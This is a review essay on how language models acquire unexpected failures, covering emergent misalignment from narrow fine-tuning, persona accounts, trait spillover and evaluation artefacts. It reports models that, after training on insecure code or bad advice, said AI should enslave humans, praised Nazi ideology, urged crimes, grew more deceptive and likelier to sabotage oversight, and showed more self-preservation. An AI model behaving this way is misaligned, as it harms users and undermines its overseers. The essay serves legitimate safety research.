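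OpenAI's investigation of its own model, *Where the goblins came from*, attributes GPT-5.5's frequent goblin metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the metaphors to other modes. This supports the idea that a narrow part of training can have unintended effects in a commercial model, although the cause here was a reward rather than example dialogues.

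### Is this ordinary shortcut learning?

Researchers have long known that neural networks take shortcuts. A network trained to recognise animals in photographs may rely on the background if cows in its training data nearly always stand on grass. Murray and colleagues accept that the mechanism is similar, but argue that the failures they describe deserve separate study. A photograph either contains a cow or does not, so the right answer is well defined. Post-training data show that a model should sometimes refuse, write code or contradict the user, but they rarely show where it should stop.

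The reply is persuasive for behaviours that depend on judgement, such as when to offer sympathy before solving a problem, but weaker for the failures with the best evidence. Whether Franklin invented the lightning rod is as well defined as whether a photograph contains a cow, and the model took a shortcut that gave the right answer to all of the roughly 250 invention questions. Ordinary shortcut learning explains that case well. The missing boundary explains why developers easily leave such shortcuts open, since questions that deserve a plain answer don't obviously belong in a dataset built to demonstrate denials.

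Shortcut learning does not predict which of many possible cues a model will adopt. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a spurious correlation is one that surprises the pretrained model, because the correlated features were unrelated in pretraining. A surprising example changes the weights more, which could explain why a few hundred examples are sometimes enough for a model to learn the correlation. But this does not explain why Haiku accepts that a sum is "true" and denies that it is "correct".

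## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

When a language model picks up a bad habit from its post-training data, such as denying correct sums, the habit usually appears on prompts that resemble the training examples in some way. But fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects with no visible connection to the examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads a model to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

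### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and responses. None of the requests mentioned security. Every response consisted only of code with a security flaw, and nothing in it pointed out the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected.

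The researchers then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned model did so about 20% of the time. It wrote that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended illegal acts. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

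These rates come from a few questions chosen to bring out such answers, so they don't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The behaviour still meets the working test for an unusual failure, because GPT-4o answered the same questions properly before the extra training and the result surprised researchers in the field.

Three control experiments ruled out simpler explanations:

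- **Secure code.** Models trained in much the same way on code without flaws did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.
- **Insecure code on request.** In another version of the data, the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The responses were the same as before, but the broad misalignment did not appear.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** Models trained to stop refusing such requests did comply with them, but did not become malicious elsewhere. The insecure-code models usually still refused. Emergent misalignment is therefore not just a loss of safety training.

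The second control is the most informative because it changed only the reason for writing the code. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention the examples suggest matters more than their content.

The effect does not depend on post-training either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same data. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a task about building a web application. The base model then gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than its post-trained version. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers were both insecure code and misaligned. One was a script that would display the words "join my cult", which is a security flaw as well as a sinister message.

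### Bad advice, bad numbers and bad rewards

Training data other than code can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model that they had instructed to be evil. They left the instruction out of the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python strings. So the behaviour spreads to new subjects, but it depends partly on the form of the prompt.

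Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) tried eight more topics, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, and the subtle kind produced slightly more. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

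The same group also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single subject, and it became misaligned in others. A reward is one number per answer, so it contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

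Broad misalignment was weaker when the training data was less artificial. Models trained on answers written by people became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned before training. A model rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks showed 0% misalignment on the main test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

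Researchers also disagree about what "broad" should mean. Anna Soligo, who has studied models trained on bad medical advice, sees this as a dispute over definitions. Her group counts subjects such as medicine and finance as separate domains, so bad advice that spreads from one to the other counts as broad. Someone who regards all bad advice as a single task would find that spread less surprising, but would still have to explain the praise for Nazi ideology.

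### Old names for birds

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In a 2025 experiment discussed by Marks and colleagues, Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for bird species. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

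The training data contain no references to states or dates. A theory of emergent misalignment that relies on harmful content or weakened safety training cannot explain this case, so an explanation of both has to be based on what the training examples share with the behaviour that follows.

### A persona inferred from the examples

Marks and colleagues propose that narrow training changes behaviour broadly by changing the character the model plays. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, because it has to predict what each would write next. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on response y to prompt x, one asks what sort of character would answer x with y. The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

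Bayes' rule makes the idea more precise. If c is a possible character, then

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful assistant is initially 999 times as probable as a malicious one. The careful assistant would respond to an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of malice by 50. After one example the careful assistant is still about 20 times as probable, but after three the malicious one is about 125 times as probable. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would provide it, and the odds hardly change. (Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but the calculation shows what the examples imply about the speaker.)

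This agrees with the control in which the user requested the insecure code, and with the bird names, which a Victorian naturalist would use but a modern assistant hardly ever would. Researchers have turned the control into a remedy called inoculation prompting, which rewrites training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour.

A model can also learn a character's behaviour from descriptions of it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although the training data included no examples of Pangolin's responses.

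### Features that change with the persona

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. To see which of these caused misaligned answers, they added each one to the internal state of the original model, a method called steering.

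Ten features stood out. In pretraining text, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several others concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Some of the misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought.

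The fine-tuning also weakens features of the original assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features whose activity fell most, including one that is especially active at the marker that opens every assistant message. Restoring this feature's activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. But removing such features from the original model often did little to misalign it. Losing them seems to make a model more susceptible to a bad persona without creating that persona.

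The misalignment caused by narrow training is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. The same number of training steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

The steering experiments are strong evidence that features learned in pretraining help cause emergent misalignment, but weaker evidence that one coherent character is responsible, because models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways and no single feature reproduced the pattern of any of them. The method also favours features that existed before fine-tuning, since the autoencoder learned from pretraining text and could easily miss something fine-tuning created. Marks and colleagues raise a similar concern, that features carried over from pretraining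 may simply be easier to interpret.

"Persona" can also refer to more than one mechanism. If r stands for a role that the model may play, the probability of a bad answer to prompt x is

P(bad | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(bad | r, x),

where the sum runs over all roles. As *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting* points out, fine-tuning could raise this probability in two ways. It could make the model behave worse in every role, or it could make a bad role appear in more situations. The persona selection model is mainly about the second.

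The persona account can also be stretched to fit awkward cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 is 8 and affirmed it in the same reply, which no ordinary character would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits and did it badly. That may be right, but if any behaviour unlike a person's can be explained as a poor portrayal, such behaviour can hardly be evidence against the account.

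### Why the model does not learn only the narrow habit

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be malicious only when asked about medicine. This would fit the training examples just as well, so the persona account must also explain why the model becomes malicious in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the reason by forcing a model to learn only the narrow habit and comparing the result with what it learns by default.

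The narrow habit was hard to produce. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with a much smaller share it hardly learned to give bad medical advice at all. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = average of −log p(bad medical advice) + β × (average KL divergence on other subjects).

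The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original chat model, and is zero if they have not moved. A large β holds behaviour on other subjects in place. The approximate results were:

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | 60% | 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Below 5% | 0% |
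| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

If β set too small a penalty, a model could appear to have learned only the narrow habit but become broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. Such a model had learned the general solution in a weakened form. They used only models that did not become broadly misaligned when scaled up in this way.

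They compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, all of which changed layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In the simplest, training adjusted a single vector that is added to the model's internal state. The other two used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, with a rank of 1 or 32. (A higher rank allows more complicated changes.) The comparison covered three properties:

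1. **Efficiency.** A solution is efficient here if it achieves a low training loss with a small parameter norm, the overall size of the trained weights. The researchers scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then the general solution's loss was lower.
2. **Robustness to noise.** They replaced the trained weights x with x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets its share. At every noise level and in all three set-ups, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
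3. **Stability in further training.** They took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. Both the vector and the LoRA models went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

The third result is the most direct evidence that ordinary training favours the general solution. The reverse also happened when the researchers added the penalty to a model that was already broadly misaligned, but this is less surprising because the penalty directly discourages general misalignment.

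Realigning a model with training on a different subject can apparently remove its broad misbehaviour but leave more of the narrow habit. When Wang and colleagues realigned their insecure-code model with health advice, it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one they had realigned with secure code. Training on another subject may mainly stop the habit from affecting the model's other behaviour.

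### Why would general malice fit medical data better?

"Be malicious" might be simpler than "be malicious about medicine", but it is less obvious why it should fit medical examples better. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that this could be because a narrow solution has to detect that a question is medical, and may sometimes fail to. Such failures greatly increase the training loss, −log p.

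Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, so its average loss is 0.51. The narrow solution gives it a probability of 0.8 on nine questions out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth, where the detector fails. The narrow solution's average probability is higher, at 0.72, but so is its average loss, at 0.66.

Another participant doubted that the detector would fail so often, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions. An unsure model could also treat a question as medical, which would not lead it to praise Hitler. This is a good objection, and the researchers had not tested their explanation.

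The same discussion also suggests that general malice may be the easy solution for these datasets because of how the data was made. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and that instruction may be easier for a model to learn as a whole than a rule about when to follow it. This explanation leaves open whether naturally occurring mistakes have the same effect, though Wang and colleagues' weaker results with human answers suggest that they may not.

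### How close this is to circuit efficiency

Soligo and colleagues use a measure that resembles circuit efficiency in the grokking experiments. Both measures compare two solutions to the same training task by how much each achieves for a given norm, and in both cases training ends up with the more efficient solution.

The efficiency theory of grokking only partly matches this case. In that theory, both circuits answer the training examples correctly, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, determines which one prevails. Here the general solution also has the lower training loss, so training would favour it even without weight decay. Soligo and colleagues do not report varying the weight decay, so its role is unknown.

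The norms also measure different things. In a small network trained from scratch, the norm covers everything the network has learned, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments it covers only a small addition to a model that already has a concept of malice. The general solution may need only a small norm because the model learned most of what it requires during pretraining. Soligo and colleagues leave open why pretraining produces such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment.

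A model with the narrow solution gives bad answers to new medical questions, so the solution generalises within its subject, unlike a memorising circuit. The order of learning also differs. Grokking requires the efficient circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one, while a model trained on bad medical advice learns the general solution without first settling on the narrow one.

When Soligo and colleagues trained a model on very few examples, repeated many times, it learned only narrow misalignment. This held up to about four different examples for rank-1 LoRA, and up to between 15 and 25 for rank 32. The threshold resembles grokking's critical dataset size, the amount of data above which the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one. But the narrowly misaligned models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin,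 so they are not clear examples of the narrow solution.

### Predicting which traits will change together

Emergent misalignment came to light by accident, but Hunter and colleagues looked for such side effects, or spillover, systematically. Their 24 traits included cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, and they strengthened one at a time by four methods:

- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
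- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example responses
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and only the first went through all four methods. The spillover from trait A to trait B, in model M with method E, is

S(A → B) = z_B(M after strengthening A with E) − z_B(M before).

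z_B is a model's average level of trait B. To compute it, the researchers converted the judge's score s for each answer, from 0 to 100, to q = (s + 0.5)/101 and then to log(q/(1 − q)). They averaged the results and divided by their typical spread for that trait. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90.

On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the trait the researchers were strengthening. Some side effects were unwelcome. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim it is sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

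The table shows how well various predictors ranked the spillover from fine-tuning:

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
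| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| The effect of B on A | 0.18 |

Examples in the prompt predicted spillover well for the Qwen base model (0.67) but poorly for its post-trained version (0.16). The system prompt is the most useful predictor in practice because it requires no training.

The average effect of training on other traits predicted spillover as well as the system prompt did, even though it ignores which trait the researchers were strengthening. Much of the spillover is therefore a general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the post-trained model and its base model, so almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of that model's post-training. This fits OpenAI's finding that training on bad advice weakens the features of the original assistant, but it also means that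 a change in several traits need not come from a new persona.

### Why the training method matters

Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait in the same model produced side effects that correlated at only 0.42. The side effects of each method correlated more strongly across different models, at 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. This result conflicts with a strong version of the persona account. If a model becomes more spiteful by selecting a spiteful character, the rest of that character's traits should follow whether the model learned spite from examples or from rewards.

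The symmetry of effects between traits also varied with the training method. If two traits belong to the same characters, strengthening either should strengthen the other. Under reinforcement learning, the effect of trait B on trait A predicted the effect of A on B fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Under fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.18.

A defender of the persona account could reply that the methods give different evidence about the character. Fifty written responses show a tone, a level of confidence and many other habits besides the intended trait, while a reward applies to responses the model wrote itself. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never isolate a single trait. They fine-tuned all three models on the same examples, so quirks in the data may also explain part of the 0.71.

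This reply preserves the account by making the character depend on every detail of the data, but that makes it harder to use the account to predict anything from a trait's name. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the general direction but far from complete. However, they found that three groups of traits, which partly resemble dimensions of human personality, account for about half of the variation in their results.

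### Are narrowly trained models realistic?

Most of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on thousands of very similar examples, or on a few dozen. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) warn that such models may not represent ordinary ones well. They examined 33 narrowly trained models, six of which showed emergent misalignment. They ran 10,000 random texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its internal states at each of the first five tokens.

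The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the random texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added this difference to the internal state of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. The models had apparently learned a constant bias towards the subject that all their examples shared. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and may not create such a bias, so part of the broad change in these experiments could come from the uniform data.

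Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. They could not rule out other artificial effects. This method makes more realistic experiments possible, but it does not show that earlier results would still hold in them.

Results from mixed data give some support to both sides. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment when only 25% of the health advice in a dataset was wrong, so not all the examples have to be bad. But the correct examples were also about health, so the dataset still covered a single subject. When Soligo and colleagues diluted bad medical advice with enough good advice on other subjects, general misalignment disappeared, but the tendency to give bad medical advice nearly disappeared too.

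The warning applies mainly to conclusions about how developers make general-purpose assistants. As Betley and colleagues note, companies often fine-tune models for a single task, and narrow training is normal for those models.

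## How such failures are found, checked and re-tested

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and a social media post made the car wash failure known. People found most of the other failures by looking for them. Search methods differ in how much access they require, and a method that is good at finding failures is often poor at explaining them.

### Seven methods compared

| Method | Case | Access needed | Strength of causal evidence | Typical error |
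|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | The car wash question | A chat window | Very weak | Taking one striking answer for a general failure |
| Paired prompts | Ciphers with probable and improbable messages | Prompts and answers | Strong for what in the prompt matters, weak for why | The two prompts differ in more than one way |
| Training on invented facts | Reversed facts, two-hop questions | Fine-tuning or training from scratch | Strong for the effect of the training data | Assuming that ordinary pretraining has the same effect |
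| Prediction from the training objective | Common and rare tasks | Knowledge of the training method, plus prompts | Moderate | Overlooking another theory that predicts the same result |
| Automated search | Denial of correct sums | Thousands of prompts and a judge | Weak | Trusting a faulty judge, or reading the results as everyday rates |
| Tracing to training data | Tülu 3's denials about inventions | The training data, and ideally the means to retrain | Weak before retraining, strong after it | Missing other examples that contributed |
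| Study of circuits | Addition | The weights | Strong for the model studied, if researchers intervene | Mislabelling a component, or assuming that other models work alike |

User reports cost nothing and cover questions that no researcher would think to ask, but they are unreliable, partly because users' standards change. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes in which people judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, because people had become harder to please.

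Anyone can test a complaint that a model has got worse by asking it the same questions every day. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, did this with 78 questions that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Each change had a standard error of 1.8 points, so the differences could easily be chance. The test could also have missed a real decline of two or three points.

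Paired prompts are more informative, as long as the right answer is not always the same. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers* reports that GPT-4's success rate on questions about whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June 2023. Critics replied that the model's behaviour had changed, not its ability. On a list of only primes, a model that switched from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no would show the same kind of fall, even if it could not recognise primes at either date. Adding numbers that are not prime would reveal this. Li and colleagues' selectivity measure serves the same purpose for the car wash scenarios.

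Training on invented facts lets researchers control what a model has seen. But Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models to limit cost, so they needed other evidence about pretraining, including evidence from influence functions.

Researchers can predict a failure from the training objective without access to the network, and the prediction is more convincing if they make it before they see the results. But it explains little about how the network produces the failure. In the discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, Neel Nanda recommended asking which algorithm would give the right answer and how a transformer's weights could implement it. His suggested explanation for the reversal curse, a one-way look-up table, is a hypothesis about a circuit, and researchers can test it only by examining the network's internals.

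These methods are therefore most convincing when combined. Researchers can use SURF to find a failure, TURF to identify training examples that may have caused it, and retraining to test whether they did. They can also measure spillover in other models to learn which side effects of fine-tuning to look for, though this does not explain the side effects.

### Telling a failure from an artefact

A wrong answer can come from chance, odd wording, a faulty test or a limit on how much the model may write. Chance is the easiest to rule out, by asking the same question repeatedly. A model that is right half the time will get all ten answers wrong in only about one in a thousand sets of ten. The ten samples should be spread over more than one hour. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, report that the quality of GPT-4o's output varied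 in daily and weekly cycles even when the version, settings and prompt stayed the same.

Random error mainly affects borderline questions. When NinjaHawk asked Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 standard test questions four times, it got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. But small differences between models can still be noise, because a test has a limited number of questions. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, puts this noise at about 1–1.5% for LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

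Rephrasing the prompt shows how widely a failure occurs. If the failure disappears under every new wording, it was probably specific to the original prompt. If it persists under most rewordings but not all, as Haiku's denials of correct sums did, the wordings that avoid it are clues to the cause.

A human baseline, like the one in the car wash poll, guards against badly posed questions. The comparison is fair only if people and models get the same wording and answer options.

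Calderon and colleagues' encoding test can rule out the possibility that a model failed because a fact was missing from its weights. For a single question, a follow-up like Jo's about how the car would get washed may be enough to rule this out.

The grading needs checking too. According to the Croatian technology magazine Bug, Stanford researchers found serious errors in about one AI benchmark in twenty. One test accepted "5 USD" as correct but rejected "5 dollars" and "5.00 USD". Using language models as graders introduces other errors. According to *Large Language Models*, their agreement with human judges fell towards 70% when the competing models were close in quality, and they could favour longer answers or whichever answer came first. Swapping the order of the answers and having people check a sample would catch much of this. Human checks may be getting rarer, however. de Wynter (2024)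 reviewed more than 2,000 papers in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* and found growing use of models as evaluators and more claims about reasoning made without human evaluation.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, usually hides failures instead of creating them. One remedy is to test models on questions written after their training cutoff. DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did much worse on programming problems published after their release or cutoff dates, according to the same overview.

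Human scores can also help detect leaked test questions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was slightly easier, but the models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. Shojaee and colleagues therefore tested models on puzzles they could generate themselves, and the results started a dispute about another kind of artefact.

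### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and checked every move with a simulator.

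Models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, although they were well below the token limit. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

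The first objection is about output length. Moving N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. The table uses an assumed 10 tokens per move. Its last column also uses an assumed 99.9% accuracy on each move, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a list without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
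| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost none |

On these assumptions, a complete answer for 13 or more disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens, so failure there would not be evidence about reasoning. Even when the answer fits, accuracy collapses between 8 and 12 disks (last column), although the model's skill at each move stays the same.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tried to test whether models knew the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi without making them list every move. It asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment calls the test preliminary but takes the result as evidence that the models' reasoning was intact. That conclusion is too strong, because the program is a standard textbook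 exercise that a model could reproduce from memory without being able to apply it.

The comment also disputes that puzzles with longer solutions are harder. In Tower of Hanoi, choosing the next move is easy at every step. In Blocks World, another of the four puzzles, the solution is much shorter, but there are many possible moves at each step and finding the shortest solution is computationally hard. A model might therefore manage a hundred moves in Tower of Hanoi and fail at a much shorter solution in Blocks World.

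The other main objection is that some puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The original tests used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but with that boat the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. A score of zero on those puzzles is therefore purely an artefact of the test.

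Neither objection explains all of the paper's results. In Checkers Jumping, the remaining puzzle, two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Even with 50 checkers on each side, that is only 2,600 moves, or 26,000 tokens at the same rate of 10 tokens per move, yet accuracy collapsed in this puzzle too. The model may, however, need far more tokens to find the moves than to list them. The objections also don't explain the decline in thinking. The models may have detected that they could not finish and stopped early, but nobody has established this.

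Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm in the prompt did not help, which they regard as a further sign of weak reasoning. An accumulation of small errors would explain this result at least as well, because a model that already knows the method gains little from reading it again and can still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

The River Crossing results for six or more pairs should be discarded, and the Tower of Hanoi results are clearer evidence of a limit on carrying out long procedures than of a failure to generalise. By the working test, they resemble errors in twenty-digit multiplication, where the task is too long for the model. A better experiment would use only solvable puzzles and ask the model for a few moves at a time from random positions within a solution. If accuracy per move stayed the same as the number of disks grew, the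 length of the solution would explain the collapse, but if it fell, the model would have failed to extend the rule to larger puzzles. All the models in the dispute are now old, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about current ones.

### Fifty findings tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, examined how long published findings stay true. They repeated the tests for 50 widely cited language-model findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The study appeared on 2 November 2026 as an interactive web page and has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, remarks that months of review would probably have made the study's results out of date.

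For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the results by release date and read off its value for the end of September 2026. The relative effect, e, compares this value with the original result. It is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if the effect has disappeared. A finding counts as expired once e is 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake. If e is a simple ratio, that finding expires when the trend line falls to 11%.

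| Verdict | Share of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 44% | Miscounting letters, errors in arithmetic in other bases |
| Weakened | 34% | The reversal curse, failures on two-hop questions |
| Persists | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 6% | AI judges' preference for their own answers |

Within 15 months of publication, most of the 50 findings had either expired or become much weaker. Most of the expired findings are failures of ability. Those that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about six weeks after researchers described the habit, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

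Searches such as SURF may be less reliable when the judge comes from the same family as the model under test, because the judges increasingly rate their own answers more favourably than others.

Letter counting is the best-known of the expired failures. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", which contains three. This is partly because of how they receive text. If a model's vocabulary splits the word into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two tokens that don't show the individual letters. To count the r's, it must have learned how each token is spelled and then add up the r's across both. The error seemed so odd because a model that can spell the word out has the knowledge it needs to count correctly.

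The percentages apply only to these 50 findings, not to language model research in general. Developers are most likely to know about and fix widely cited failures. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in some models, because the verdict depends on the trend line. People also still use older models. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautioned in the same report that fake references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

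### Why a failure fades

When newer models do better on a test that exposed a failure, their developers may have removed the cause of the failure. But the models may also have learned the published test, or they may compensate for the old weakness by reasoning in writing.

Queen and Zou reused the original prompts, some of which had been public for years, so there is a serious possibility that the models had learned the test. This can happen without any deliberate effort by developers, because models learn from web text that includes papers, news articles and jokes about "strawberry". New questions of the same kind can expose it. A model that has only memorised the "strawberry" answer should still miscount the letters in an invented word, and one that has learned the car wash question may still fail when something other than a car has to be at the destination.

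Reasoning could plausibly have compensated for both of the expired failures. A reasoning model can write "strawberry" one letter at a time and keep count, and it can note each carry in a base-9 sum, even if the network is no better than its predecessors at answering immediately. Researchers can check for such compensation by switching off the reasoning or, where that is impossible, by comparing how many reasoning tokens the model uses. McCoy and colleagues compared token counts and found that o1 still had more trouble with rare tasks than with common ones, even when it got them right.

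Reasoning probably explains some of the weakening of the reversal curse, since it removed most of GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions. Pretraining text that gives facts in both orders would also help. Researchers could check whether newer networks learn facts differently by training them on invented facts in one order and testing them without reasoning. Even a good score might not mean that they do, because the models that succeeded in tests by Coda-Forno and colleagues still seemed to store the two directions separately.

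The evidence for real improvement is stronger for two-hop questions. Greenblatt's test largely ruled out memorised answers and written steps, and Gemini 3 Pro did far better on it than GPT-4, so newer models seem better at combining facts internally. It is unknown whether they do this by storing facts in more layers or in some other way.

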